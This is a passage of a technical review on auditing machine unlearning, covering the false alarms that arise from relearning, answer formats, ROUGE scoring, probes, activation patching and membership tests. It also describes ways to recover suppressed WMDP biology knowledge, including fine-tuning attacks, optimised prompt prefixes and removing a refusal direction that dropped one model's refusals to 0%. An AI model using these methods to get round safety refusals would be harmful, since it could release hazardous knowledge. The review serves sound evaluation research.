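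The gain is the change in a metric between the start and end of relearning. Suppose the retrained model's score rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and the unlearned model's from 0.35 to 0.65. The gains are 0.15 and 0.30, so the ratio is 0.5, meaning the unlearned model gained twice as much from the same training. A ratio of 1 means both models gained the same amount.

Dorna and colleagues used the ratio to grade metrics. In their view, a model should not score as unlearned on a good metric if the content then returns unusually fast. They tested models from eight unlearning methods on TOFU. Word overlap (ROUGE) scored 0.48, meaning the unlearned models typically gained about twice as much on that measure as the retrained model. Extraction Strength scored 0.68. The probability of a reworded answer scored 0.98, which implies almost no difference from the retrained model.

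The choice of metric can therefore decide whether relearning seems to reveal hidden content. Part of the spread arises because the researchers tested each metric only on models that already scored as unlearned on it. An auditor judging a single model should choose the metric in advance and report the ratio for several other metrics as well.

The ratio also doesn't account for each model's starting score, which makes it vulnerable to the repair problem. The example below adds a second unlearned model, B, whose unlearning method pushed its score far below the retrained model's.

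| Model | Before relearning | After relearning | Gain | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | – |
| Unlearned model A | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Unlearned model B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

B looks worse than A by the ratio, but it finishes level with the retrained model. A finishes above the retrained model, so it has knowledge or skill that the retrained model lacks. B may have gained so much only because fine-tuning removed an artificial suppression. Models suppressed in this way are common. When Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, five scored well below the retrained model on a combined measure of memorised content. Reporting the final scores next to the ratio would keep an auditor from mistaking B for A.

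B could still hold hidden content. Two models can end with the same score because both have learned everything the training examples offer, and since the score can't go above 1, a long enough relearning run will hide any difference. Recording the scores at regular intervals and comparing the whole curves is more informative. If B's score climbs from 0.10 to 0.40 within a few steps, passes the retrained model's score and only later converges with it, that is a reason to suspect that some of the content had survived.

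The ratio is also unstable when the unlearned model barely changes, because that change is the denominator. A tiny difference in the model's score can then move the ratio from near zero to the maximum. If the retrained model gets slightly worse, the ratio becomes negative and meaningless. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the two gains separately, with their variation across random seeds.

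A retrained model also gives a fairer standard than a fixed limit on recovery. Yang and Yeung found this when their own retrained models failed the limits they had first set. On TOFU, the comparison adds only a short relearning run. Ataee and Triantafillou had no retrained Zephyr or Llama for WMDP, so their study supports conclusions about false alarms only through indirect comparisons like those above.

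### Rewards computed from the answer

Some kinds of fine-tuning can teach the model the deleted answer without ever showing it that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the program scores an answer by its overlap with the deleted text, the score carries information about that text.

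Suppose an invented author was born in Lisbon and the model has never seen any text about her. When asked for her birthplace, it guesses Lisbon once in every 200 tries. If it writes eight answers per training step, it will guess Lisbon about once every 25 steps. That answer matches more of the deleted text than the others do, so it gets a higher reward and the model becomes more likely to say Lisbon again. After a few hundred steps, the model may give the right city every time without ever having seen the biography, because the rewards have guided its guesses toward the answer.

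The model finds a long answer faster if the reward counts matching words, because it can then work out the answer piece by piece. A reward for an exact match gives no signal until the whole answer is right. Multiple-choice answers are even easier to find, because there are only four options.

A model that retains the answer will usually produce it sooner during training, since it starts with a higher probability of saying it. But the auditor can tell whether it was sooner only by running the same training, with the same reward and number of samples, on a model that never learned the answer. Testing on questions that were not used in the reward prevents the reward from leaking their answers directly. The reward can still teach the general style of the answers, which matters if the final score also counts overlapping words.

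### Steps, formats and learning rates

How quickly content returns depends on the fine-tuning as well as the model. O'Brien and colleagues compared ten earlier studies that had tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge by fine-tuning. Each study's maximum number of unique examples ranged from 2 to 54,258, and its maximum number of training steps from 8 to 3,000. The return of content after fine-tuning therefore means something very different at the low end of these ranges than at the high end.

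The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also matters. Ataee and Triantafillou used 0.00001, which they describe as the cautious end of a usual range that goes up to 0.00005. They tried only one setting and expect a stronger attack to recover more from every model. A stronger attack could also teach more to a model that never saw the content, so raising the rate may increase both sensitivity and false alarms.

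Feng and colleagues found that the format of the training text can affect how quickly unlearned content returns. They took two models that had unlearned WMDP biology, one from multiple-choice questions and the other from full documents. They then fine-tuned each model separately on retain data written as questions and as documents. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. A slow return may therefore mean only that the auditor picked the wrong format. Two models are comparable only if the auditor has tried both formats on each.

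An auditor can more easily choose the training length and learning rate by first trying several of each on two control models. One is known to hold the content but has learned to suppress it, and the other was never exposed to it. A setting is usable if the content returns in the first model and the second model's score does not change. The auditor then uses that setting, without further adjustment, on the unlearned model and on new controls that measure the error rates. If no setting separates the two kinds of control, relearning cannot show whether the unlearned model still holds the content, even if its score rises sharply.

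The scoring method needs the same care. After relearning, the models that Feng and colleagues tested came close to the original model's accuracy when scored by the most probable answer letter. When scored by the probability they assigned to each option's text, their accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly for the model unlearned with NPO. The letter-based score may have risen because the models got better at answering lettered questions, or because fine-tuning restored the knowledge in a form that only lettered questions could reach. Giving a never-exposed model the same fine-tuning would help to decide between these explanations, because a similar rise in its letter-based score would point to better test-taking.

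## Tests that read answers from multiple choice, text overlap or internal states

Every audit turns a model's behaviour into a score, and the scoring can make the model appear to have knowledge it does not have, even if the auditor neither optimises a prompt nor fine-tunes the model.

### Multiple choice without the knowledge

A model that lacks the knowledge tested by the WMDP biology questions can still use clues in the answer options. A score of 30% therefore doesn't show that a model has some of that knowledge, even though luck would rarely move a guesser's score more than 2.4 points from 25%.

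O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the answer options without the questions, then dropped every question that all three got right, which removed 405 of the 1,273. Three random guessers would all have been right on about 20. If the models had been as accurate as they were but their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only 160 to 210. They were therefore probably using the same clues, such as a right answer that is longer than the wrong ones, although some may also have seen the benchmark in training.

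The remaining 868 questions still contain clues. The most strictly filtered model scored 35% on them, nearly seven standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, so an auditor who used guessing as the baseline would confidently conclude that the model had learned the biology.

On the 1,076 questions with hidden options, the auditor compares the probabilities of the four answers after correcting for their length. This set excludes questions such as "Which of the following is the most...?", which make no sense without the options. Hiding the options brought the filtered model down to guessing level and reduced sensitivity only slightly, since the unfiltered model still scored 12 points higher, compared with 13 on the full multiple-choice test.

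### Which answer format gives the false reading?

Feng and colleagues put one optimised prefix in front of the WMDP biology questions and scored an unlearned model in two ways. The model got 53.9% when they took the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer, and 26.3% when they checked the text it generated.

The letter score may be too high. One of the four letters always has a higher probability than the other three, even if the model was about to write nonsense, and the prefix may only have changed how the model chooses among them.

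The score for generated text may be too low. An unlearned model can refuse or produce garbled text even when it holds the answer, and a grader can reject a right answer phrased in unexpected words. The meaning of 26.3% also depends on whether the prompt listed the options. If it did, 26.3% is about what guessing would give. If it didn't, guessing would explain almost none of the roughly 335 right answers.

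Two controls would help decide which score to trust. One is to run the same search on a never-exposed model. If its letter score also climbs to about 54%, the letter score is unreliable. The other is to score the original model on generated text. If it also gets only about 26%, that format cannot detect the knowledge, so a low score isn't evidence of removal. The closest existing evidence counts against the letter score, because when O'Brien and colleagues tried attacks on the internal states of their filtered models, multiple-choice scores rose but scores when the answer options were hidden did not.

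Feng and colleagues also used their compression test to compare answer formats. They searched for short prompts that would produce the right answers to 100 questions from each part of WMDP, using Zephyr-7B and two unlearned versions of it. When the right letter only had to score higher than the other three, unlearning reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, unlearning reduced the rate much more. When the model had to write out the answer, the version unlearned with NPO tended to succeed more often than the original. NPO is very unlikely to have taught the model any biology, so some of those successes must have another cause, perhaps that a short prompt steers that model more easily.

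The researchers recommend reporting the results from every format side by side. This shows where the formats disagree, but the auditor still needs the two control models to tell which format is wrong.

### Wrong answers in the right words

Many audits score written answers with ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words shared by the model's answer and a reference answer. One version, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference.

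Suppose the question is "In which city was the novelist Mara Ellingsen born?" and the reference answer is "The novelist Mara Ellingsen was born in the city of Lisbon."

| Model's answer | Correct? | Words matched | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The novelist Mara Ellingsen was born in the city of Oslo. | No | 10 of 11 | 0.91 |
| She comes from Lisbon, on the coast of Portugal. | Yes | 2 of 11 | 0.18 |
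| Lisbon. | Yes | 1 of 11 | 0.09 |
| I don't know. | No | 0 of 11 | 0 |

The wrong answer scores highest because it repeats the question, which already contains every matched word except "of". The second answer matches only "the" and "of", so even there the score gives no credit for Lisbon. A retrained TOFU model is especially likely to cause this kind of false alarm, because training on the remaining authors taught it to answer in full sentences of the same form.

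One remedy is to score only the words that carry the fact. Lee and colleagues do this for their own metric because a model can predict the stock phrases around a name even if it never learned the name. Another remedy is to use a language-inference model to check whether the two answers mean the same thing. Requiring a recall of exactly 1 is less reliable, because if the reference is just "Lisbon", a model can get full marks by listing ten cities that include it.

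### Facts that belong to the retain set

A correct answer can also cause a false alarm if a retrained model would give it too. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that still gives 1472 as the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland. If the retain set contains that fact, the answer isn't evidence that unlearning failed.

Their tool, LUCID, converts the forget and retain texts into knowledge graphs, in which each fact links two things by a relation, as in (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). It deletes from the forget graph every fact that also occurs in the retain graph, then has a language model write questions about the rest. On the MUSE benchmark, this removed 32% of the 24,763 facts in the news data and 34% of the 41,123 in the books. By a loose measure, MUSE's own questions about the books covered 2,922 facts, of which only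 473 remained after the deletion.

The researchers then tested four unlearned models on the news questions with and without the shared facts. Removing the shared facts cut the number of answers with a ROUGE recall of 1 by 71% to 73%. The researchers attribute this drop to false positives, but part of it occurred because the second test had 45% fewer questions. For a model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent, the share of answers with a recall of 1 fell from 10.5% to 5.3%. If the smaller test is a subset of the larger one, about 17% of the deleted questions had such answers, roughly three times the rate on the remaining questions. The shared facts therefore inflated the result, but by less than the raw counts suggest.

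The remaining 5.3% doesn't measure how often unlearning failed either. LUCID deletes only exact matches, so it misses shared facts that the two graphs express differently. In a manual check, 76% of the extracted facts were accurate for news and 61% for books. The underlying model, Llama 2, also learned a lot about Harry Potter before MUSE's fine-tuning, which comparing the two sets of text cannot reveal. An auditor can catch such cases by asking MUSE's retrained model every question and setting aside the ones it gets right.

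### When a probe learns the task

A linear probe multiplies each number in a layer's internal state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The auditor fits the weights on examples with known labels, such as true and false versions of a fact, then measures accuracy on new examples. This is risky because fitting the weights is itself a form of training. A probe with 4,096 numbers per layer to work with, as in a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, can fit almost any labelling of up to about 4,000 examples.

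Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They were studying whether a language model's internal states encode parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of 45 labels and used the same label wherever the word appeared. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

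| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network with 1,000 units can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, infers from low selectivity only that nobody can tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something spurious.

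Random-label control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a plain lookup table solves the control task, so the task is an odd match for natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, and an auditor shouldn't compare selectivity between models as if it measured the probe alone.

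In unlearning audits, the forget texts and the comparison texts may also differ in wording or subject. The internal states of any model will reflect that difference, and testing with random labels cannot detect this problem.

### Probes on models with nothing to find

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, measured how accurate a probe can be when it has only differences in wording to go on. They collected texts that a model can recite, such as the opening of the MIT software licence, and wrote a paraphrase of each that the model cannot recite. They fitted a probe to tell the two groups apart, leaving out one text and its paraphrase, and tested it on that pair. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%. But when they repeated the procedure with two sets of unmemorised paraphrases, accuracy in the middle layers reached about 70% on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B. An auditor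 who used 50% as the baseline would have wrongly reported memorisation.

They therefore subtract the paraphrase result from the main one. Even this corrected gap can appear without memorisation. It averaged 0.323 across the layers of a small trained model, Pythia-70M, and 0.188 across the layers of an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. In the untrained model the gap was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last, while in the trained model it peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer. Comparing single layers is therefore safer than comparing averages.

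Rupa and Andy, working with a small model and nine planted secrets, also had a clean model that had never been exposed to the secrets. The probe's accuracy on the clean model was 66.1% at the best layer. They then trained a model that had memorised the secrets to imitate the clean one until it almost never produced them, and the probe still reached 92.2%. The difference suggests that the imitator retained some information about the secrets, although a single clean model is not enough to show how much probe accuracy varies.

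A probe can also mislead an auditor by scoring below 50%. After one unlearning method, the probe classified every held-out text wrongly. Swapping its labels would make every classification correct, so it still separated the texts perfectly, though an auditor might mistake the score for complete erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or its complement, whichever is higher. This correction also lifts useless probes above 50%, so it needs a new baseline. With random labels, the best corrected score across five layers reached 92.9% about one time in 20.

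Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used retrained models as the control. They trained one probe on the original model and another on the unlearned model to recognise text from TOFU's forget set, and penalised disagreement between the probes. They measured residual knowledge as the information about the label, in bits, that the two models share. Five unlearning methods on three model families left 0.07 to 0.45 bits, while the retrained models had 0.002 to 0.003. Every model received the same sentences, so wording alone cannot explain the difference.

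The ranking of the methods is less reliable. According to the paper's equations, the information removed and the information remaining should add up to what the original model held, whatever the unlearning method. For the Llama model, the sum ranges from 0.63 bits with gradient ascent to 0.89 with RMU. Errors of that size could easily reorder methods with similar scores. With only one retrained model per family, it is also unknown how high a clean model might score.

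A clean model can score well above zero. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) notes that a probe can often identify a forgotten class in a classifier retrained without it, because the class resembles classes the classifier did learn. It recommends retraining several models with different random seeds and checking, layer by layer, whether the unlearned model falls within their range.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, built such a range from ten retrained image classifiers. They compared the models' internal states on a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry. On the forgotten images, the retrained models had an average similarity to one another of 0.80, so a pass mark of 0.9 would have failed even a model that had unlearned them perfectly. They report a mismatch only if a model falls outside the range in at least 95% of 10,000 resamplings of the ten retrained models,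 and they don't treat a result inside the range as proof of forgetting.

### Moving one model's internal states into another

Activation patching copies internal states from one model into another and measures the effect on the answer. Lee and colleagues' score, which separated their two pools of models better than any other metric, does this in two stages.

In the first stage, the auditor gives the original and retrained models the same question and answer. At one layer, the auditor replaces the original model's internal states with the retrained model's at the positions where the model predicts the answer's key words. The log-probability of those words usually falls, because the retrained model's states lack the fact. The auditor repeats this for every layer and keeps the layers where the log-probability falls by more than 0.05 nats.

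The second stage repeats the procedure with states from the unlearned model. If unlearning removed the fact, the fall should be as large as before:

layer's erasure = (fall with the unlearned model's states) / (fall with the retrained model's states), limited to the range 0 to 1

The score for a fact is an average over the layers, with more weight on those that had a larger fall in the first stage. In one example, the answer was "historical fiction" and researchers had trained the unlearned model to say that it didn't know. At layer 13, the fall was 1.299 nats with the retrained model's states and 0.299 with the unlearned model's, for an erasure of 23%. The overall score was 0.209, so most of the fact was still recoverable.

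This design guards against several of the errors above. It needs no trained probe and scores only the key words. The original model's remaining layers could restore part of the answer, but they could do the same with the retrained model's states, so the ratio largely corrects for this.

One validation test in the paper is weaker than it looks. Models that had not seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000 at the smallest size. The first two results are good evidence that the score tracks exposure. But the third model was also the reference, so it would have scored 1.000 whatever the method's error rate. A second retrained model with a different seed would be a proper known negative.

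The upper limit of 1 also hides damage, because a model whose states ruin every prediction scores 1 too. If no retrained model exists, an auditor can run the second stage alone. Across 150 unlearned models, this gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.994. But a ranking has no threshold for counting a model as clean, so an auditor can't use it to judge a single model.

### Removing a direction and a matched control

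Some unlearned models may still hold the content but refuse to give it. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the internal states. An auditor can estimate that direction, remove it while the model answers, and see whether the score on the forget questions rises. Any interference with the internal states might change a multiple-choice score, so for comparison the auditor also removes a matched control direction, built by the same steps, and several random directions.

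One researcher applied this test to six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology content. Only one had a direction that clearly controlled refusal. Removing it cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing control directions did not affect the score either. Refusal was evidently not keeping this model's score down. The test was inconclusive for the other five models.

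The researcher also tried removing the direction that separates the unlearned model's states from the original's on forget-set prompts. This raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original. Removing control directions gave no significant gain, so general disturbance is an unlikely cause. But some of the gain could still be an artefact, because the researcher used the original model's states to define the direction and didn't test a model that had never learned the content.

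The written explanations point to one such artefact. Among the answers that changed, 23% had the right letter but no support for it in the text, compared with none of the answers that the model had right all along. The sample was small, but the difference suggests that the letter score overstated the recovery.

### The control for each kind of score

A model that never saw the content but otherwise closely matches the audited one is useful for every score. The table lists what to run on that model, as well as checks that need fewer resources.

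| Score | Control to run | Distrust a positive result if |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | The same questions on a never-exposed model, and the options without the question | The never-exposed model scores about as high as the unlearned one |
| Written answers | The same questions and grader on the original and never-exposed models | The never-exposed model often gives answers that the grader accepts |
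| Word overlap | The retrained model's answers, and wrong answers in the reference's wording | Either scores close to the unlearned model |
| Any question about the forget set | The same question to a retrained model | The retrained model answers it correctly |
| Probe | Random labels, two sets of unlearned paraphrases, an untrained model and several retrained ones, at the same layer | Any of them approaches the unlearned model's accuracy |
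| Activation patching | A second retrained model, in place of the unlearned one | It scores as low as the unlearned model |
| Removing a direction | Matched and random directions, and the same procedure on a never-exposed model | Any of them produces a similar gain |

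## Tests that compare membership scores or output distributions

In some audits, the auditor computes numbers from the model's outputs, such as its loss on each deleted record, and checks whether they look as they should after a real deletion, without trying to draw the content out of the model. Since the auditor neither optimises a prompt nor trains the model, false alarms come mainly from misjudging what a clean model's numbers look like. In 2026, two research teams measured these false alarms directly by testing models retrained without the deleted data. In both studies, a common form of test rejected some of these clean models every time.

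### When a clean model fails a membership test

A membership audit usually tests whether a model treats deleted records differently from records it never saw. The auditor scores every record in both groups and computes the AUC for telling the groups apart. Auditors commonly take an AUC near 0.5, the chance level, as a sign of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this interpretation in *Deletion You Can Check*, using models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records.

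They used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two collections of text, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books). They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records, chose 200 of them for deletion, and retrained from the same starting point on the other 800. Their membership score allows for some texts being harder to predict than others:

membership score = loss of the tested model on the record / loss of the model before fine-tuning on the same record

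A low ratio means that the model has become much better at predicting the record, as it would after training on it.

Before judging any unlearned model, Gulati and Wunder average the AUC on retrained models over three training runs. They use the comparison only if this average is between 0.45 and 0.55, because outside that range even a perfect deletion would look like a failure.

| AUC after exact retraining | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
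|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

ArxivMIA passes, but BookMIA fails badly. The BookMIA runs varied so little (standard deviations of 0.016 and 0.023) that all six retrained models must have fallen outside the band. An auditor who used the band as a pass mark would have wrongly flagged all six clean models.

The choice of unseen records probably explains this result. BookMIA separates passages that language models probably saw in pretraining from passages they probably did not. Gulati and Wunder took the fine-tuning records, both the 800 retained passages and the deleted ones, from the first group and the unseen records from the second. Training on the retained passages probably made the models better at predicting any passage from the first group. The AUC of 0.122 fits this explanation. A deleted passage had a higher ratio than an unseen one only about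 one time in eight, so the retrained model appeared to remember passages that it had never been fine-tuned on.

When the researchers replaced the unseen records with 300 unused passages from the first group, without changing the models, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. This is good evidence for a mismatch in this one case, but they devised the fix after seeing the failure and did not try it on Llama. The records in the two collections also differ in length. Every BookMIA passage reached the 512-token limit and almost no ArxivMIA abstract did, so the source of the records may not explain the whole difference between the collections.

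Checking the model before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem, because the AUC at that stage was about 0.46 for both collections. The mismatch appeared only after training on the retained records, so the auditor needs retrained models to find it.

Even with a retrained model as the reference, different membership tests can rank unlearning methods differently. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) calibrated each membership test on a retrained model and then applied it to unlearned ones. The choice of test determined which of two unlearning methods appeared closer to retraining.

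### Changes in loss without any deletion

An auditor who has the model from before unlearning can also measure how far its loss on the deleted records has moved. Some movement has nothing to do with deletion. Gulati and Wunder express it as a fraction of the movement that retraining causes:

shift = (loss after the change − loss before) / (loss after retraining − loss before)

| Change to the model | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
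|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning data, new random choices | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update on 200 new records | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retraining without the deleted records | 1 (by definition) | 1 (by definition) |
| Retraining, then the routine update | 0.911 | 0.947 |

Chance variation between training runs has little effect here, but the routine update moved the ArxivMIA model 13% of the way to retraining although nobody had deleted anything. The last row shows a potential source of false alarms. If a developer retrains correctly and then updates the model before the inspection, an auditor who requires a shift of at least 0.95 will fail the model on both collections.

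Gulati and Wunder set a looser standard. The shift must be at least 0.5 on the deleted records and no more than 0.2 in either direction on the retained ones. The AUC must lie in the chance band, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) may rise by at most 10% on retained and held-out text. A single trained model must meet all these conditions, so a good average across runs is not enough.

On ArxivMIA with Llama, all three retrained models passed, but none of the tested configurations of three unlearning methods did. Two methods combined training on the retain set with either gradient ascent or NPO. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the original model to match it on retained records and differ from it on deleted ones.

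The joint standard also keeps auditors from missing damage to the model. At four of the seven strengths tested, gradient ascent brought the average AUC into the chance band but multiplied perplexity on the retained records by at least 12 on average. An auditor who checked only membership would have counted these settings as successful forgetting.

There is little evidence for the standard's own specificity. It raised no false alarms on three retrained models, but with so few models, the upper bound on its false-positive rate is 63%. The retrained models also could not have failed the shift condition on deleted records, because each one set the scale for its own test. A second retrained model with a different seed would be a fairer negative case, and it would probably pass, judging by the first row of the table.

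The study's design also limits its findings. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. Gulati and Wunder chose the tolerances as practical limits and did not base them on a statistical test of equivalence. Retraining ran for 150 steps, compared with 186 for the original fine-tuning, so some of the measured shift may come from shorter training.

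### Finding deleted records is a different task

Comparing the models from before and after a deletion can also reveal which records the developer deleted. Gulati and Wunder tested four methods for this on exactly retrained models. Of the two best, one used the change in a record's loss, and the other used how closely the record's gradient matched the change in the weights. Both separated deleted from retained records almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.9936 and 0.9999.

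But when the researchers projected the results to one deleted record per 100 retained ones, only 36.5% to 79.3% of the flagged records would actually be deleted ones. By the predictive-value formula given earlier, a false-positive rate of only about 1.6% would produce the lower figure.

These figures are projections that assume the error rates stay the same when deletions are rarer. The highest ones are slightly pessimistic because, where a detector made no errors, the researchers counted one false positive among the 600 to 800 retained records they had scored, which caps the share at about 89%.

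A correct detection in this test does not show that unlearning failed, because the retrained model holds nothing from the deleted records. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, ran a similar before-and-after comparison on 64 texts. Using cross-entropy loss, they correctly identified more than 27 texts for one mistake when the developer had retrained, compared with 5 to 10 for four approximate methods. With two other scores, retraining exposed the deleted texts least. An auditor who counts such detections as failed unlearning could therefore fail a model that was properly retrained. The person who asked for deletion still has reason to worry, since anyone with both models may be able to work out what was deleted.

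### Why a test for any difference rejects safe models

Exact unlearning requires unlearned and retrained models to follow the same distribution. A two-sample test checks this by measuring the difference between the two groups of models, then measuring it again after each of many random shuffles of the group labels. The test rejects if the real difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones. When the two distributions are identical, it rejects at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

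Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, compared several measures of difference. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many smooth features of the two samples. The hockey-stick divergence allows a tolerance ε:

hockey-stick divergence = the largest value, over all possible tests, of (chance of flagging an unlearned model − e^ε × chance of flagging a retrained model)

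It is zero exactly when the inequality from the first section holds with δ = 0. At ε = 0.1, any result may be up to about 10.5% more likely for an unlearned model than for a retrained one.

They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, and chose ten images to forget. They produced 5,000 models with each procedure and split them into ten groups of 500, so that each test could be run ten times per procedure. Two procedures were clean by design because they retrained without the ten images. One used batches of 256 instead of the reference's 128, and the other made 5 passes through the data instead of 10. The table gives the share of runs in which each test rejected each procedure.

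| Procedure | Any difference from the reference (MMD) | Difference beyond ε = 0.1 (hockey-stick) | Closer to the original than to the reference (MMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained with larger batches | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Retrained with half as many steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing influential neurons) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (weakening influential weights) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
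| Training on random labels for the forget set | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The MMD test for any difference rejected everything, so its specificity on these two clean procedures was zero. Two other measures gave the same result when they allowed no tolerance. A fourth measure, KALE, rejected the shorter retraining in half of the runs and fine-tuning in a fifth of them, so it flagged a clean procedure more often than it flagged any unlearning method.

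Adding a tolerance did not solve the problem. At ε = 0.1, the test still rejected the shorter retraining every time and the larger batches in four runs out of ten, but it passed pruning and dampening in nine runs and random labels in all ten. Someone who trusted this column would conclude that three crude unlearning methods were safer than retraining with half as many steps.

These rejections are consistent with the 5% guarantee. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, a summary for general readers, says the tests control false positives at any sample size. That is true if a false positive means a rejection when the two distributions are identical. But the auditor wants to know whether the model carries information about the ten images, and two procedures can differ in many ways unrelated to those images. Collecting more samples makes false alarms from such differences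 more likely, because the test can then detect smaller ones.

Theory also gives a reason not to require exact equality with a retrained model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) analyses a simple regression model trained in two stages. If two such models learn the same data in different orders, gradient ascent on the forget set makes their behaviour diverge exponentially. They cannot both stay close to the retrained model, so a strict enough test will reject at least one.

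Ribero summarizes this work as showing that adjusting an existing model always leaves a permanent footprint of the deleted information, but the theorem supports a narrower claim. The gap between the two models comes from the order of training, and a model can be far from the retrained one without containing anything about the forget set.

### Asking which model is closer

Ribero and colleagues' solution is to add the original model to the comparison. The hypothesis under test becomes

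MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original)

and the test rejects only if the unlearned models are significantly closer to the original ones. The last column of the table shows the result. Neither clean procedure raised a false alarm in ten runs, while fine-tuning, pruning and dampening failed every time. Even if the 20 clean runs count as one sample, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 14%, and it applies to two retraining procedures, one forget set and one small network. The researchers used simplified versions of the unlearning methods, so the results do not rank those methods as practitioners would use them.

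Being closer to the retrained models than to the original ones is a weak requirement. Suppose a developer retrains from scratch 60% of the time and otherwise releases the original model unchanged. MMD depends on averages, so this mixture lies exactly 60% of the way from the original distribution to the retrained one. It passes, even though 40% of the released models have forgotten nothing. A method that removed six of the ten images and left the other four might also pass. The random-label method's success is therefore hard to interpret, because the test cannot distinguish complete removal from removal of slightly more than half.

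False alarms remain possible. If the forget set has little effect on the model, the original and retrained distributions almost coincide, and a clean model trained with other settings may be far from both. Those settings then mainly determine which one it is closer to. This did not happen in the experiment, even though the forget set was only ten images. However, nobody has tested many combinations.

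Ribero and colleagues suggest another hypothesis that would fit the auditor's question better, namely that the unlearned models follow the same distribution as models from *some* procedure that retrains from scratch on the retained data. This hypothesis would allow any batch size or training length and should exclude the 60% mixture. They know of no practical way to test it and call it an open problem. An auditor would have to search over training procedures, and also limit which ones count, because a contrived enough procedure could produce almost any model.

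All these tests need hundreds of models per group, which is impractical for large language models. Drawing thousands of outputs from one unlearned and one retrained model is feasible, but it tests only whether those two models differ. Two separately trained models nearly always differ a little, and a two-sample test with enough outputs will detect the difference.

A test with too few samples has the opposite fault and may be unable to reject anything. Yang and Yeung found this with a test that compares forgotten and invented facts by ranking how far the model's loss on each has moved. With four facts of each kind, only 70 arrangements are possible, so the *p*-value can never be below 1/70, or about 0.014. After correction for testing 20 unlearned models at once, a rejection needed a *p*-value of 0.0025. The test therefore excluded none of the 820 models in the study, however much they remembered.

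Sixteen invented facts allow 4,845 arrangements, and the same test excluded 498 models. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent, within the noise of retraining, to a model that had never learned the facts. For the rest, the test had only failed to show that they remembered the facts.

### Unseen text that looks remembered

Du and colleagues call it "false memory" when a model behaves as if it had trained on text it never saw. This happens because the unseen text resembles the training data and because language is repetitive. Similarly, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) notes that classifiers retrained without deleted examples may still label them correctly simply because they generalise.

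With a fixed threshold, false memory produces false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, which are Du and colleagues' main concern. If trained and unseen texts already have similar scores before unlearning, similar scores afterwards are weak evidence that unlearning worked.

In U-LiRA+, the proposed remedy, the auditor plants texts with deliberately wrong labels. For example, in a task that classifies a comment's writer as young or old, the auditor might label an obviously young writer's comment "old". A model is unlikely to give that label unless it has trained on the example. The auditor puts half of the planted texts through training and unlearning and keeps the other half out as known negatives. For each text, the auditor also trains two sets of shadow models, one that learned and unlearned the text and one retrained without it. The auditor then fits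 a normal curve to each set's scores to see which history better explains the audited model's score.

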